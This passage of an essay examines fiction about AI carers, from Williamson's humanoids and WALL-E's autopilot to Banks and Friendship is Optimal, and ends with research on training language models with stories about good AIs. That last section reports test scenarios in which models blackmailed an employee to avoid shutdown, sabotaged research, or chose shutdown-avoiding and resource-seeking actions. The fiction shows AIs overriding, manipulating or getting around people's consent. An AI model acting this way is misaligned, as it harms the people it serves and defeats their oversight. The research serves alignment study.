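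Williamson told Larry McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that he wrote "With Folded Hands" just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people wonder which other well-meant inventions might end in disaster. In his notes he gave the theme as "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive". He noticed another source only much later. He had spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Mexico, where his mother was afraid of scorpions, bears, mountain lions and kidnappers. The house had a mud floor with scorpions on it, so she kept him in a crib his father had built, long after he needed to get out and crawl, and he felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them.

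Williamson's childhood memory supports a milder conclusion than the one in his notes. The scorpions were real, and the crib was a reasonable precaution that lasted too long. The humanoids are perfect only at carrying out their order. A machine that also judged perfectly when a child needs to crawl would have cleaned the floor and let him out.

William H. Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”* celebrates "With Folded Hands" as a winner of the Libertarian Futurist Society's Hall of Fame award, which honours fiction that favours freedom. Williamson was less sure of the politics. He deeply distrusted benevolent protection, but he also told McCaffery that total freedom could be as destructive as total control.

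### Campbell suggests a way out

Campbell bought "With Folded Hands" without changes. He then suggested that Williamson look into Joseph Rhine's research at Duke University on telepathy and similar supposed powers. If people had such powers and machines didn't, people might be able to beat the humanoids. *Star Wars* later made Luke Skywalker necessary in the same way.

In the sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), a band of misfits can read minds, move objects by thought or travel between the stars without a ship. A physicist named Clay Forester reluctantly joins them after the humanoids shut down his research and give his bored wife a drug that wipes her memory. He and a girl who can teleport set out to change the Prime Directive at its source. But the humanoids build a new brain with the same powers, then capture the rebels and alter their minds. Forester wakes thirty years later and no longer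 sees any reason to resist.

Williamson said he was half convinced as he wrote that nothing could ever destroy a perfect machine. He meant the ending to be a tragedy, told from the viewpoint of people whom the humanoids had brainwashed into thinking they were happy. About 50 newspapers reviewed the book, and he found that no two reviewers understood the ending the same way. McCaffery assumed the humanoids had lost. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a notice of a later edition, described the novel as more hopeful than the original story.

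Williamson called the ending unsatisfactory, but the confusion isn't all his fault. Readers judge how well off a character is mainly by what he feels and says, and the humanoids have tampered with both. Forester's contentment shows only that the treatment worked. His earlier wishes are better evidence, and he had risked his life to avoid the treatment.

### The autopilot's old order

In Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008), people have buried the Earth in rubbish and left on a cruise that a company called Buy n Large advertised as lasting five years. Seven hundred years later, their descendants are still aboard the starship *Axiom*. They lie in floating chairs, drink their meals through straws and talk through screens to people beside them. Their bones have shrunk, and they can barely stand. Back on Earth, a small rubbish-collecting robot called WALL-E finds a living plant. A probe named EVE takes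 it to the ship, where it is supposed to trigger an automatic voyage home.

The ship's autopilot, AUTO, tries to get rid of the plant. In 2110 the head of Buy n Large decided that the clean-up had failed, and secretly ordered the autopilots to take control and never return to Earth. The captain points out that a living plant proves the order is out of date, but AUTO considers this irrelevant and tells him that people will survive on the *Axiom*. The captain shouts that he doesn't want to survive, he wants to live. Then he struggles to his feet and switches the autopilot off.

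Andrew Stanton, who directed WALL-E, said in interviews in 2008 that he hadn't set out to preach about the environment or people's weight. He thought of the passengers as big babies who needed to stand up, and based their condition on the bone loss astronauts suffer. He said the film's theme was "irrational love defeats life's programming". The robots' programming stood for the habits people fall into to avoid the messiness of dealing with one another.

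AUTO runs the *Axiom* well but never asks whether its order still serves the people it was meant to protect. The ship's computer does much better. When the captain gets curious about some soil from the plant, the computer answers his questions about the sea, farming and dancing until late into the night, and this help makes him want to go home.

### What resistance achieves

Tyrannical care gives the human characters an urgent problem, but most of them don't solve it. Kuno's escape has no effect on the Machine, which later breaks down by itself. Forster may not have minded this. Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* quotes him as writing in 1930 that "two people pulling each other into salvation" was the only theme he found worthwhile. At the end of the story, Vashti and Kuno find each other in the dark, and he kisses her. Sledge and Forester lose completely. Only the captain wins, because AUTO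 has an off switch within his reach.

The cleverer the machine is, the worse its opponents do. The humanoids come closest to superintelligence, and Williamson, who thought hard about what that meant, let them win twice. A writer who wants people to defeat an oppressive carer generally has to make it less capable as well as less kind. A doctor locked indoors by a superintelligence has something to fight against, but she is no more likely to beat it than to find the plague cure before it does.

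### The missing premise

None of these machines aims for everything that people want. Forster's has hardly any goals, the humanoids pursue safety, and AUTO carries out an order. The stories make a good case against giving great power to a machine with a badly chosen goal. To conclude that complete care of any kind would ruin people, we must also assume that people need certain things they can't have while a far more capable being looks after them, however well it understands those needs.

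Much of what the characters have lost doesn't fit this description. Kuno recovered his sense of space by walking on a platform inside the Machine, and he says he thinks he would have been content with that if he hadn't started wondering about the ventilation shafts. When WALL-E accidentally knocks out a passenger's screen, she looks around and discovers the ship has a swimming pool. Underhill wanted to keep his hammer. A carer that understood these people could have given them what they lacked while still supplying the medicine.

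The premise is more plausible when applied to danger and to being needed. A woman who wants to cross a desert at the risk of her life can't do it while an AI stands ready to rescue her. If the AI promises not to rescue her, she is no longer in its complete care. (Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* is about people in roughly her position.) Once the humanoids feed Underhill's family, nobody needs his earnings, and giving him a pretend job wouldn't change that.

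Complete care rules out some good things, but it is much less clear that losing them amounts to ruin. Most people in rich countries will never risk their lives in a desert, and don't seem to miss it. Many retired people are happy even though no employer needs them, but they usually have friends or grandchildren who need them.

The phrase "complete care" can also mean two things. A machine might do everything for people that it can, and the three stories give good reasons to fear that. Or it might want everything that is good for them, in which case it would count the loss of their freedom and usefulness as harm, and would stop helping where that harm was too great.

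### A kind mind and a woman who says no

Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus* (2025) has a gentler carer. Scientists pick up a signal from space containing the recipe for a virus, which joins nearly everyone on Earth into one contented mind. Thirteen people are immune. One of them, Carol Sturka, is a romance novelist in Albuquerque who wants nothing to do with the joined. They are unfailingly nice to her and bring her whatever she asks for, including a real hand grenade when she sarcastically requests one. They tell her they love her books as much as Shakespeare. Some of the other immune people are quite happy with the arrangement, and one borrows Air Force One and lives like a playboy.

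The joined allow Carol almost everything that the humanoids forbid. But they also want her to become one of them, which they compare to throwing a life preserver to somebody who is drowning. They need her cells to make a virus that works on her, and they won't take any from her body without her consent, but they can use eggs she froze years earlier. They seem to treat consent as a rule to get around rather than something they value. They also refuse to kill any living thing, or even pick an apple, so much of humanity will starve within about ten years. The joined are patient, honest and generous carers, but their goal is still badly chosen.

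Gilligan told Polygon that he wasn't really thinking of AI, because he had the idea years before ChatGPT, but he didn't want to tell viewers what the series was about. He told Variety "I hate AI," and the credits say that humans made the show. Critics still saw a chatbot in the hive's eager, flattering manner, and the comparison is fair. It also shows a fault that neither Forster's Machine nor the humanoids have, which is giving people what they ask for when a friend would refuse. The hive lets Carol have a grenade, which the humanoids would never have done.

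### Enfeeblement without a villain

In Forster's "The Machine Stops", people brought their condition on themselves by over-reaching in their desire for comfort. Some AI researchers take this possibility seriously and call it enfeeblement, the loss of skill, initiative or control that comes from leaving everything to machines.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, lists dependence on machines among the ways advanced AI could do lasting damage. If people hand over more and more important tasks, they may lose the ability to govern themselves and come to depend on machines completely, as in *WALL-E*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses both the film and Forster's story in *Human Compatible* (2019). By his estimate, about 100 billion people have spent a trillion person-years, or ten years each, learning what earlier generations knew and passing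 it on. They had to, because their civilisation would otherwise have died with them. Once machines can keep and use the knowledge, people lose that practical reason to learn it, and Russell thinks this would be very hard to reverse.

*WALL-E* makes recovery from dependence look easy. After 700 years of lying down, its passengers get up, and the captain leads them out to farm, promising the children they will grow "pizza plants". The closing credits show the crops growing, with robots helping. Forster's ending is more consistent with the premise, because people have forgotten how everything works and most of them die when the Machine stops.

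Russell's main proposal could almost be a reply to Williamson. He argues that instead of having fixed objectives, machines should be uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from how people behave. A machine like that would see from Underhill's face that he minded losing his hammer, and give it back. But Russell doesn't think this would cure enfeeblement, because people may really prefer an easy life, even one that leaves their grandchildren helpless. He thinks the remedy has to be cultural, and that people will need to value being able to do things for themselves.

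If the machines were always reliable and always kind, most lost skills wouldn't matter much, just as it rarely matters that few of us can light a fire without matches. The dangerous skill to lose is the ability to notice when the machines have gone wrong and do something about it. Vashti's neighbours had lost it, which is why they learned to enjoy the gasping in the music. People also need this skill to find out whether their machines are reliable, so they can't safely give it up by assuming that the machines are.

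*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose control even if they kept all their skills. Governments, companies and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need them. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a firm needs workers and customers. If AI can fill these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want, and any that keep people in the roles out of loyalty risk losing to competitors that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies loses little by ignoring a strike. All this could happen without any machine being hostile or seizing power. Kuno says similarly that the Machine would let people die if it could work without them.

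A benevolent superintelligence that was free to act could presumably foresee this and prevent it. The paper is about how we might instead end up with many obedient AIs, each serving its own ministry or company.

There is little evidence yet on whether today's AI weakens people, even in schools, where researchers have studied it a good deal. A Stanford review published in 2026 found few studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. This is roughly what Russell would expect, and it suggests that the kind of help matters more than the amount. A tutor takes better care of a pupil by making her attempt the next step than by handing her the answer. But these studies compare students over a short time, so they don't show how AI would affect a generation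 that has never had to manage without it.

### Something for Underhill to do

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* starts from the opposite case, where the machines work perfectly and people have lost only their usefulness. He suggests five defences against an empty life: pleasure, rich experience, activities worth doing for their own sake, artificial purposes such as the goal of a game, and traditions and relationships that require something of a particular person.

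Sledge has plenty of pleasure after his operation, so pleasure alone doesn't distinguish Bostrom's utopia from the humanoids' hospital. Bostrom's other four defences need the freedom that the humanoids take away. Under a better Prime Directive, Underhill could mend screen doors for fun and enter carpentry competitions. He would still miss supporting his family, and none of the defences quite replaces that. The physical side of enfeeblement would be the easiest to deal with, because the technology Bostrom imagines could keep the *Axiom*'s passengers fit however long they lay in their chairs.

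In "With Folded Hands," Underhill believes that his young daughter, Gay, will be a great musician, and he and his wife have scraped together the money for her lessons. She gives up because the humanoids play so much better than she ever could. Their prohibitions don't cause this loss, and a wiser and kinder machine would outplay her just as easily.

People don't always react as Gay does, though. Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players since the late 1990s, yet far more people play chess now than then, mostly against each other. The humanoids have ended any hope Gay had of being the finest musician alive, as other people's talent does for nearly every child who takes lessons, but she could still play in a quartet with her friends.

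## Stories in which the AI acts freely and the stakes are personal

If Gay did join a quartet, a novelist could write about whether the cellist was in love with her, and a machine that played better wouldn't spoil the plot. A few science fiction writers have taken this approach, leaving a superintelligence's powers intact and making the plot depend on something private that only the person concerned can settle. If these stories succeed, writers can keep people relevant without limiting the AI, as long as the plot doesn't need people to save the world.

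### A ship that feels guilty

In Banks's *Excession* (1996), a black sphere appears in space and resists every attempt to probe it. The Culture's Minds argue about it in something like email. Meanwhile the Affront, a species that enjoys cruelty, steal a fleet of Culture warships and try to seize the sphere. Some of the Minds had lured the Affront into this because they wanted an excuse for a war that would end the cruelty.

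People hardly affect the main plot, which the critic David Pattie describes as "played out over their heads by the Minds" (quoted in Fetlińska, 2018, *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*).

In the human story, the *Sleeper Service* wants to reconcile two former lovers, Dajeil Gelian and the diplomat Byr Genar-Hofoen. The ship had helped to bring them together. Genar-Hofoen was unfaithful, and Dajeil retreated to the ship, where she has kept her pregnancy on hold for forty years. The ship blames itself, so it agrees to go to the sphere only if the two meet. When Dajeil says she doesn't want to see him, the ship's human-looking avatar wails that it has brought him all this way, pulls its feet up onto the seat and hugs its legs.

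The *Sleeper Service* has secretly built a war fleet, yet it can't get two people to make up. It could presumably alter Dajeil's memories until she was delighted to see him, but the Culture treats thoughts as private, and the other ships despise the one ship that reads minds. Even without this taboo, which a sceptic might call a limit on the AI, the *Sleeper Service* would have reason to leave her mind alone, because it wants a real reconciliation and wouldn't get one by rewriting her.

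Readers disagreed about what Banks had gained. Kirkus Reviews (1996) found the novel brilliantly inventive but "a mess", and thought that chattering spaceships couldn't make up for the absence of real characters. Nymeria (2016), a reader who had admired the people in Banks's earlier novels, cared less about those in this one. Russ Allbery (2011), by contrast, eagerly read about the ships' politics, which reminded him of how volunteers run open-source software projects, and wanted much less of Dajeil and her "self-indulgent problems".

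Both complaints may have the same cause. Whether to forgive a man and have his child is a serious question, and large enough for plenty of novels, but it looks petty next to a war and an object that frightens the Minds. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Excession* compares the book to children's stories with animals as the main characters, where humans have little to do with the plot, but points out that Dajeil and Genar-Hofoen influence one of the ships that matters. They have this influence only because the ship is fond of them.

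### Fifty billion people and a concert

*Look to Windward* (2000) makes the private questions harder to dismiss. Banks sets most of it on Masaq', an Orbital with about 50 billion inhabitants, according to Kirkus Reviews. Hub, the Mind that runs Masaq', fought in the Idiran War. Locus describes it as haunted by the death of its identical twin and by the deaths it caused, each of which it remembers perfectly. Ziller, a composer in exile from the planet Chel, is writing a piece to mark the arrival at Masaq' of light from two suns that the war destroyed eight hundred years earlier.

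An envoy named Quilan arrives from Chel, supposedly to persuade Ziller to go home. His wife died in the civil war that the Culture's meddling set off, and he took the job because his superiors promised he wouldn't survive it. His real mission, as Abigail Nussbaum explains in *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), is to destroy Hub, which would kill some five billion people, about a tenth of the inhabitants. The Chelgrians have a real heaven, and the Sublimed members of their species who run it have decreed that the war dead can't enter until an equal number of Culture citizens have died.

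Hub finds out about Quilan's plan and stops him, saving five billion people by itself. The book is suspenseful only because Banks doesn't tell readers how much Hub knows. But Hub can't settle whether Quilan has anything to live for, or whether it can live with its own memories. They die together at the end of the concert. In Andy Johnson's reading, the resolution of the plot also resolves the characters' traumas.

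The ending is moving, but it is hard to reconcile with Hub's kindness. A good doctor who shared a widower's despair would try to get him help, and the Culture must have excellent help to offer. Banks also still relies partly on the Culture's border, since the danger comes from a foreign planet and an old war.

Ziller's part of the story would work without the foreign bomb plot. He asks Hub whether it could write a piece that he would take for his own, and it says it could. He composes anyway. Everyone on Masaq' can hear the concert from home, but Hub can't seat all fifty billion of them in the arena for the first performance, and people trade so many favours for tickets that they more or less reinvent money.

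### What Armstrong's Powers grant and refuse

Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to write about a utopia with no hidden flaw, secret enemy or outside threat, in which internet trolls and fanatics would also be happy. In his story *The Adventure*, an old man named Grant dies in pain before his daughter can reach him. He wakes up young in a simulated world, where his granddaughter, now vastly cleverer than he is, shows him around. Superintelligences called the Powers oversee the whole society from the background.

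The Powers allow people almost anything, but large changes take time and effort. Grant can grow a dining room a kilometre long by thinking about it, or eat a sweet that lets him speak Amharic for a while. When his granddaughter offers him lessons in modifying his own mind, he refuses to be treated like a child and demands full control at once. She warns him, then hands him a laptop.

He begins by making himself more cautious. This makes him notice more dangers, so he keeps adding more caution. When she next visits, he is shivering in giant robot armour inside a fortress hundreds of kilometres long, and he drops a flying city and a nuclear bomb on her. She resets his personality. When he asks who gave her permission, she cites the contract he signed to have his body frozen, the approval of about 98% of the world's subcultures, and the permission he is about to give her, which he then gives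 while swearing.

Permission given after the fact is usually worthless. Sledge, in "With Folded Hands", was also grateful after the humanoids operated on him. Grant's permission is worth more because his granddaughter has restored him to how he was before his first adjustment, so the man who approves of the rescue is the same man who made the demand. More troublingly, he also realises that she predicted the disaster and let it happen as a lesson.

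The Powers forbid three main things. People may not alter themselves so far that they stop being human. They may not be deceived about anything important, so the Powers put the truth in the back of everyone's mind. People can still act as if they believed something else, and a few have earned the right to real delusions. Finally, nobody may become permanently independent of the Powers, because the Powers couldn't step in if the independents' society went bad.

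The ban on independence is the one a human character might have fought over, but Grant takes no part in the argument. Two minds far above Grant's level debate it and settle on a mixture of values: 56% from the mind that favours more independence, 37% from the other and 7% from the general consensus.

The quarrels that do involve Grant are about things that can't be made plentiful, such as membership of a group that doesn't want every applicant. Anyone can visit the Eternal City, a partly digital Rome, but to join, a person must pass a test designed for them. Grant and two companions must cross a hundred kilometres of desert full of killer sandworms. He spends a decade studying the worms and would happily spend another. The tests let the city stay selective without forcing any applicant to give up hope.

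Another quarrel is about everyone's future. Grant campaigns for nine years to get humanity to explore its own solar system as well as sending probes across the universe. His final speech starts a riot, but the Powers make sure nobody dies. He wins and becomes the first biological man to walk on the dwarf planet Eris, though sixty-three other more or less human beings got there before him.

One mind in the story proposes a general method for making conflict pleasant. If somebody has a 30% chance of winning an ugly confrontation, society can replace it with any contest that he has a 30% chance of winning. This would work well for rivals who only want to beat each other, but much less well for politics, because a race with the right odds wouldn't show whether exploring Eris was a good idea. The Powers also arrange matters so that people will probably choose well, as Asimov's Machines did. According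 to the story, they often give way when people are serious, but Grant never tests this by wanting something they think foolish.

### A yes that the AI knows how to get

*Friendship is Optimal* (2012), fan fiction by a writer called Iceman, is about a less flexible machine. The toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on its cartoon *My Little Pony*, and an AI expert named Hanna builds an AI to run the game as Princess Celestia, the cartoon's ruler. According to TV Tropes, the AI has one basic drive, "to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies", and it must get people's consent. It offers to upload their minds into the game, where they will live as ponies.

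The AI understands psychology so well that, as TV Tropes notes, it could arrange events to make almost anyone agree, even though this is the one decision that seems to be left to each person alone. If it makes a man an offer every month and each has only a 5% chance of persuading him, the chance that he is still refusing after five years is 0.95^60, or about 1 in 22. He will probably give in sooner if his neighbours have all left and the shops have closed.

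The consent rule doesn't protect him much, because the AI only needs his agreement and doesn't care whether he decides for himself. In the spin-off story *Always Say No*, described on TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal* page, the AI enlists a former soldier to help reach people who are ready to upload.

The uploaded ponies are happy. The AI gives them friends, lovers and puzzles that suit them, and some of these companions are minds it has created for the purpose. Gwern's essay on the cartoon, *MLP*, says that readers split evenly between seeing a utopia and seeing a particularly horrifying dystopia. A typical reaction, it says, is that the story's world "would be hell, but it's better than our world today". Some of the horror comes from the fixed theme, because a man who values having hands, or being left alone, can be satisfied only after the AI has persuaded him to want something else.

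Iceman's story is dramatic mainly while characters are deciding whether to say yes. Once a character agrees, he can't go back, and the AI looks after him so well that little can go wrong. The plot therefore depends on a personal choice even though the AI is winning from the start, and readers can argue about whether each character chose well.

### Why Prime Intellect has to fall

Roger Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and put it online in 2002. A programmer named Lawrence builds a supercomputer that obeys Asimov's Three Laws. The computer discovers how to control matter, makes everyone immortal and rebuilds the universe so that people can have nearly anything they ask for. The novel's web page describes a future with no war, famine, crime or sickness "and nothing to do".

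Caroline, whom Prime Intellect has rescued from her deathbed, takes up dying as a sport. She makes contracts that forbid it to help her until the instant of death, when it restores her. Later she learns it has destroyed distant alien life as a possible threat to humanity. She tracks down Lawrence, finds he can't control it either, and works out with him how to force it to undo everything. They wake up naked and young on an Earth with no other people. They raise children there, and both eventually die.

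For most of the book, the stakes are as personal as they are for Dajeil. Williams, in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, calls it "really a story about people". But he ends it by giving two humans power over the universe, because of how he designed the machine. Prime Intellect's First Law forbids it to allow a permanent death. Caroline wants a life that can end, which is the one important choice about her own life that the machine will never let her make. It can reverse everything else she does. Nobody can amend the rules, because the machine won't let even Lawrence repair it, so Caroline can't change her own situation without ending the machine's rule over everyone.

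Armstrong's Powers might have made Caroline petition for fifty years, but she could have hoped for an exception. Bostrom's idea of zones where utopia is suspended would also have suited her. Williams ruled out such compromises when he gave the machine its laws, so his plot needed a revolution. The revolution is high-handed, since Caroline and Lawrence decide the fate of the human race without asking anyone else.

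Williams also says his characters are miserable because people need to keep growing, since happiness is a state and life is a process. He had known blackjack card counters so skilled that they could barely hide their boredom while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. He writes that in the empty world, another day of life becomes worth working for because Lawrence and Caroline can't be sure of having it.

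Williams's own experience suggests a gentler remedy than abolishing civilisation. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, he explains that he stopped work on a sequel because he had started experimenting in his garage with papercrete, a building material made from paper and cement, and it had given him "a purpose". Prime Intellect could have let Caroline take up a similar project, though it couldn't have let the work kill her.

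The restoration may not be real. Williams suggests that in an unwritten ninth chapter, Caroline and Lawrence might wake up back in the machine's world. Prime Intellect would then have staged their whole life on the empty Earth, because it had learned that what people ask for isn't always what they need.

### How private questions survive a superintelligence

The plots of these stories depend on consent, grief, love, status among equals, identity, and the choice of whether to change oneself. A superintelligence leaves some of these more secure than others as sources of plot.

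Grief lasts only if the AI lets people keep it. A machine could end Grant's sorrow at losing his daughter in a second, but only he can say how much of it he wants to keep. When his granddaughter offers him something for the pain, he tells her that it is his grief and she can't take it away. She agrees, and gives him a remedy that is supposed to stop only the useless circling thoughts. He then builds a cemetery of hundreds of islands, with a palace for his daughter and a bare stone for a dental assistant whose surname he isn't sure of.

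Love provides a plot only when a character insists on a particular person who is free to refuse. The *Sleeper Service* in *Excession* can't manufacture what it wants, because it wants two particular people to forgive each other. Somebody who just wants to be loved is easier to satisfy, and the AI in *Friendship is Optimal* will create a devoted pony for him.

Status among equals is a more lasting source of personal stakes, because even a superintelligence can't put everyone first. If ten friends each want to be the best cook in the group, nine will be disappointed, however clever the AI is. It could give each of them a separate world full of admirers, but this wouldn't satisfy anyone who cared what the other nine thought. In Armstrong's story, most people are content to be slightly ahead, so small differences are enough and nobody has to be miserable.

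Stories about changing oneself give a writer the most material, but the change can undermine the experiment. Grant is close to superintelligent by the time he reaches Eris and merges with Boon, a mind that the Powers made by extrapolating his own. He has to decide whether the result will still be him, and he can't compute whether he should care. But by then he is no longer an ordinary man, so his choice doesn't show what an ordinary man could do in such a world. Dajeil is a better test because she only has to decide whether to have a baby.

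On this evidence, people can matter in a story without any limit on what the AI can do, but the AI must leave certain decisions to them and let those decisions stand. Prime Intellect doesn't let them stand, and Iceman's AI barely leaves them to people in the first place. Hub and the *Sleeper Service* do better on both, though neither would leave the doctor any work to do on the plague.

### The work that happens offstage

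Stories like these rarely show what the superintelligence does all day. Hub looks after fifty billion people, but readers mostly see it talking to a few of them. Grant's only direct message from the Powers is a scorched piece of parchment that tells him to find himself. Readers learn very little about how such a mind would divide its attention between two emergencies, or whose wishes it would overrule. *Excession* shows the most. Allbery wanted more of its ships and guessed that they were the hardest part to write.

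These stories also tend to have few readers. Armstrong published his online, Iceman wrote for fans of a cartoon about ponies, and Williams estimated in 2003 that 5,000 to 10,000 people had read his novel. They had left $750 in his online tip jar, about 8 to 15 cents per reader. Banks sold far more books, but his books haven't reached an audience like that of *Star Wars* either.

Small stakes can't be the whole reason these stories put people off. When Armstrong described how hard it was to write a utopia, a reader replied that most sitcoms and soap operas take place in one. Nobody in them is in much danger, and the plots are about embarrassment, friendship and small changes in social standing. *Her* also reached cinemas around the world with a story about a break-up. People may be put off by having to learn about forked selves and simulated deserts before they find out who is in love with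 whom. Viewers followed *Friends* for ten years partly to see whether Ross and Rachel would end up together, and no superintelligence could have settled that for them.

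## Stories written to teach AI models how a good AI behaves

People generate some recent stories about kind AIs to train language models, so these stories hardly need human readers. A language model first learns to predict the next words in an enormous amount of text, including novels, film summaries and researchers' descriptions of what a dangerous AI might do. When a developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it predicts what such a character would do next, partly from how AIs behave in that text. If those AIs mostly lie to people and refuse to be switched off, the model may do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and one proposed remedy is to add stories in which the AI behaves well.

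Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a small demonstration in which a model learned a behavior from a description of a character. Researchers trained the model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German.

Alexander Turner, who studies the problem at Google DeepMind, told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. A science fiction writer who commented on the article thought the idea was mistaken. He argued that fictional AIs seize power because power helps with almost any goal, so a clever enough machine would work this out without reading fiction. He may be right about a machine that already has a badly chosen goal. But a language model first learns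 to imitate text, so stories could still affect which goals it starts with.

### Five thousand novels with a helpful companion

In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Aaron Silverbook, who runs a project called Hyperstition AI, guessed that a training set of a trillion words contains about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in 70% of it. That leaves 300 million words about good AIs. A model could write a 100,000-word novel for a few dollars, so he estimated that he could double that amount for about $7,000. He received a $5,000 grant, though he also wrote that any plan for aligning AI that depends on the internet being nice is already doomed.

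Silverbook released 5,000 machine-written novels, which he describes in *Silicon Morality Plays*. About 2,000 of the plots come from popular fiction in the public domain, which he had chatbots summarise beat by beat. The other 3,000 come from WikiPlots, a database of plot summaries. The models that wrote the novels added a few random storytelling devices and a friendly AI to each plot. Silverbook's example is *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion who "doesn't turn evil in the third act". The collection contains about 880 million tokens, the pieces of words that models process, or very roughly 660 million words. That is more than twice as much as all the earlier fiction about good AIs, if his guess about the amount of that fiction was right.

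He reused old plots because models were bad at stopping at the right point and keeping track of the threads they had opened, so long stories became incoherent. An existing plot supplied a beginning, a middle and an end. Readers of a popular blog had sent in about 200 new plots, but most didn't give the models enough structure. The novels inherited plots built around people because those plots were available, not because anyone had decided that an AI should fit into human life this way.

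A retelling of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* that added an AI companion but kept Mark Twain's plot would need the AI to be ignorant, or silent at the worst moments. Huck and the runaway slave Jim plan to leave the Mississippi at Cairo and travel up the Ohio towards the free states, but they drift past the town in fog. A companion who knew the river could have told them, and Jim would have been on his way to freedom less than halfway through the book. Later, Tom Sawyer puts Jim through weeks of pointless rescue preparations, although Tom knows that Jim's owner has already freed him. A well-informed and honest companion would have to stop that too. An AI that let both episodes happen would have unexplained limits like those of the *Star Wars* droids, and a model would be learning from it what a good AI is like.

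The novels are not much fun to read. In *Hyperstition progress report*, written when there were only 500, Silverbook admitted that "to a human palate, the books still kinda suck". They mixed up characters' names, and a single novel could repeat one stock phrase a dozen times. He wasn't sure these flaws mattered for training. The educator rhorst, in *Machining Friction*, agrees that the purpose is to give models a pattern of acceptable conduct, even if the book is dull.

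### Angels who may not give medical advice

Silverbook's second collection was meant to avoid the bad examples rather than outnumber them. His team generated 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each about benevolent, vaguely angelic beings who help people in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. The instructions banned any mention of AI, robots or computers. The beings' name was a placeholder that researchers could replace with a word the model had never seen, so the model would have no villains to associate with the beings. After training, a developer could tell the model that it was one of them.

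Each story had to demonstrate three principles from a list of nearly sixty based on Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. This made it hard to find antagonists. The obvious antagonist in a story about rejecting racism is a racist, and in a story about preventing human extinction it is someone trying to cause extinction. The team had trouble getting models to write such stories and only sometimes found a way around the problem.

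The principles also limit what the beings can do. They prefer people to stay in control, avoid unnecessary powers and don't claim to act physically in the world. They may discuss biology in general terms but don't give medical advice. That rule is sensible for a chatbot that sometimes makes things up, but it would be disastrous in the plague example, because the being would have to withhold the cure. It would also restrict the healer's aide, one of the roles on the team's list.

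Not every story would be like this. If the generator picked three principles at random for each story, only about 15% of the stories would have to demonstrate at least one of the three principles that deal most directly with power: not seeking it, leaving people in control and avoiding unnecessary capabilities. The instructions also call for beings whose choices have visible results, and in some stories the being is the main character.

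### What Geodesic found

The AI safety group Geodesic Research tested both collections. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The bad action would, for example, help an AI avoid being shut down or gain resources.

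A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most writing about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding generated documents about AIs that choose well in similar situations lowered it to 9%, though these documents made up only about 1% of the training text. On a separate set of questions that had no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the difference remained after the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

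Rhorst takes these results to show that fictional accounts of AI can shape a model's behaviour. Some of the documents did take the form of science fiction, but Tice and colleagues say that they resembled short, dense articles about what an AI does in a particular situation. The team separately tested Silverbook's novels and angel stories, which did much worse, and the paper reports a negative result for story-based training.

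In one mildly encouraging exception, a model trained on the angel stories did better than the ordinary model when the researchers told it that it was one of the beings. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers had also removed most writing about AI from that model's training text. That removal by itself makes a model choose better, so the stories may account for only part of the improvement.

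Silverbook concluded that a model learns more from plain, repetitive statements that the beings are always good and that it is one of them. He compared this to babies' preference for very simple plots. He may be right, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of repetition. The successful documents also closely resembled the test questions, and Tice and colleagues think this may be the main reason the documents worked. The other two explanations they suggest are that their models may have been too small to apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes dilemma, and that most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, with the AI often in a minor part.

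If that last explanation is correct, the usual way of keeping people relevant makes a story less useful for training, because the pages a novel spends on Twain's Huck leave less room to show how his companion behaves.

### Stories about a superintelligence that follows the rules

Anthropic had more success with stories. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to stop Claude from misbehaving in certain fictional test dilemmas. In one, some models with access to a company's email blackmailed an employee named Kyle after learning that he was having an affair and was about to shut them down.

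The researchers suspected that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories usually do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits their suspicion, since a model playing a different character would be less likely to act like Claude.

To test the idea, they gave a model the constitution and prompted it to write fiction about "superintelligent AI" that embodied it. They then took a different model, one that had not yet become a chatbot, and trained one copy on 14 million tokens of these stories followed by ordinary chat transcripts, and another copy on the transcripts alone. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail or the other test dilemmas, but the copy trained on them misbehaved significantly less than the other copy.

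Training on a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, but because the set mixed the two, we can't tell how much the stories contributed. In a more direct test, the researchers added about 12,000 stories to their other documents, and misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories showed an AI with what the researchers called good mental health, which stayed calm and set boundaries, and they narrated its thoughts. Many were about ordinary situations, such as an awkward conversation with a user. Kutasov and colleagues think the emphasis on mental health helped, but they grant that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

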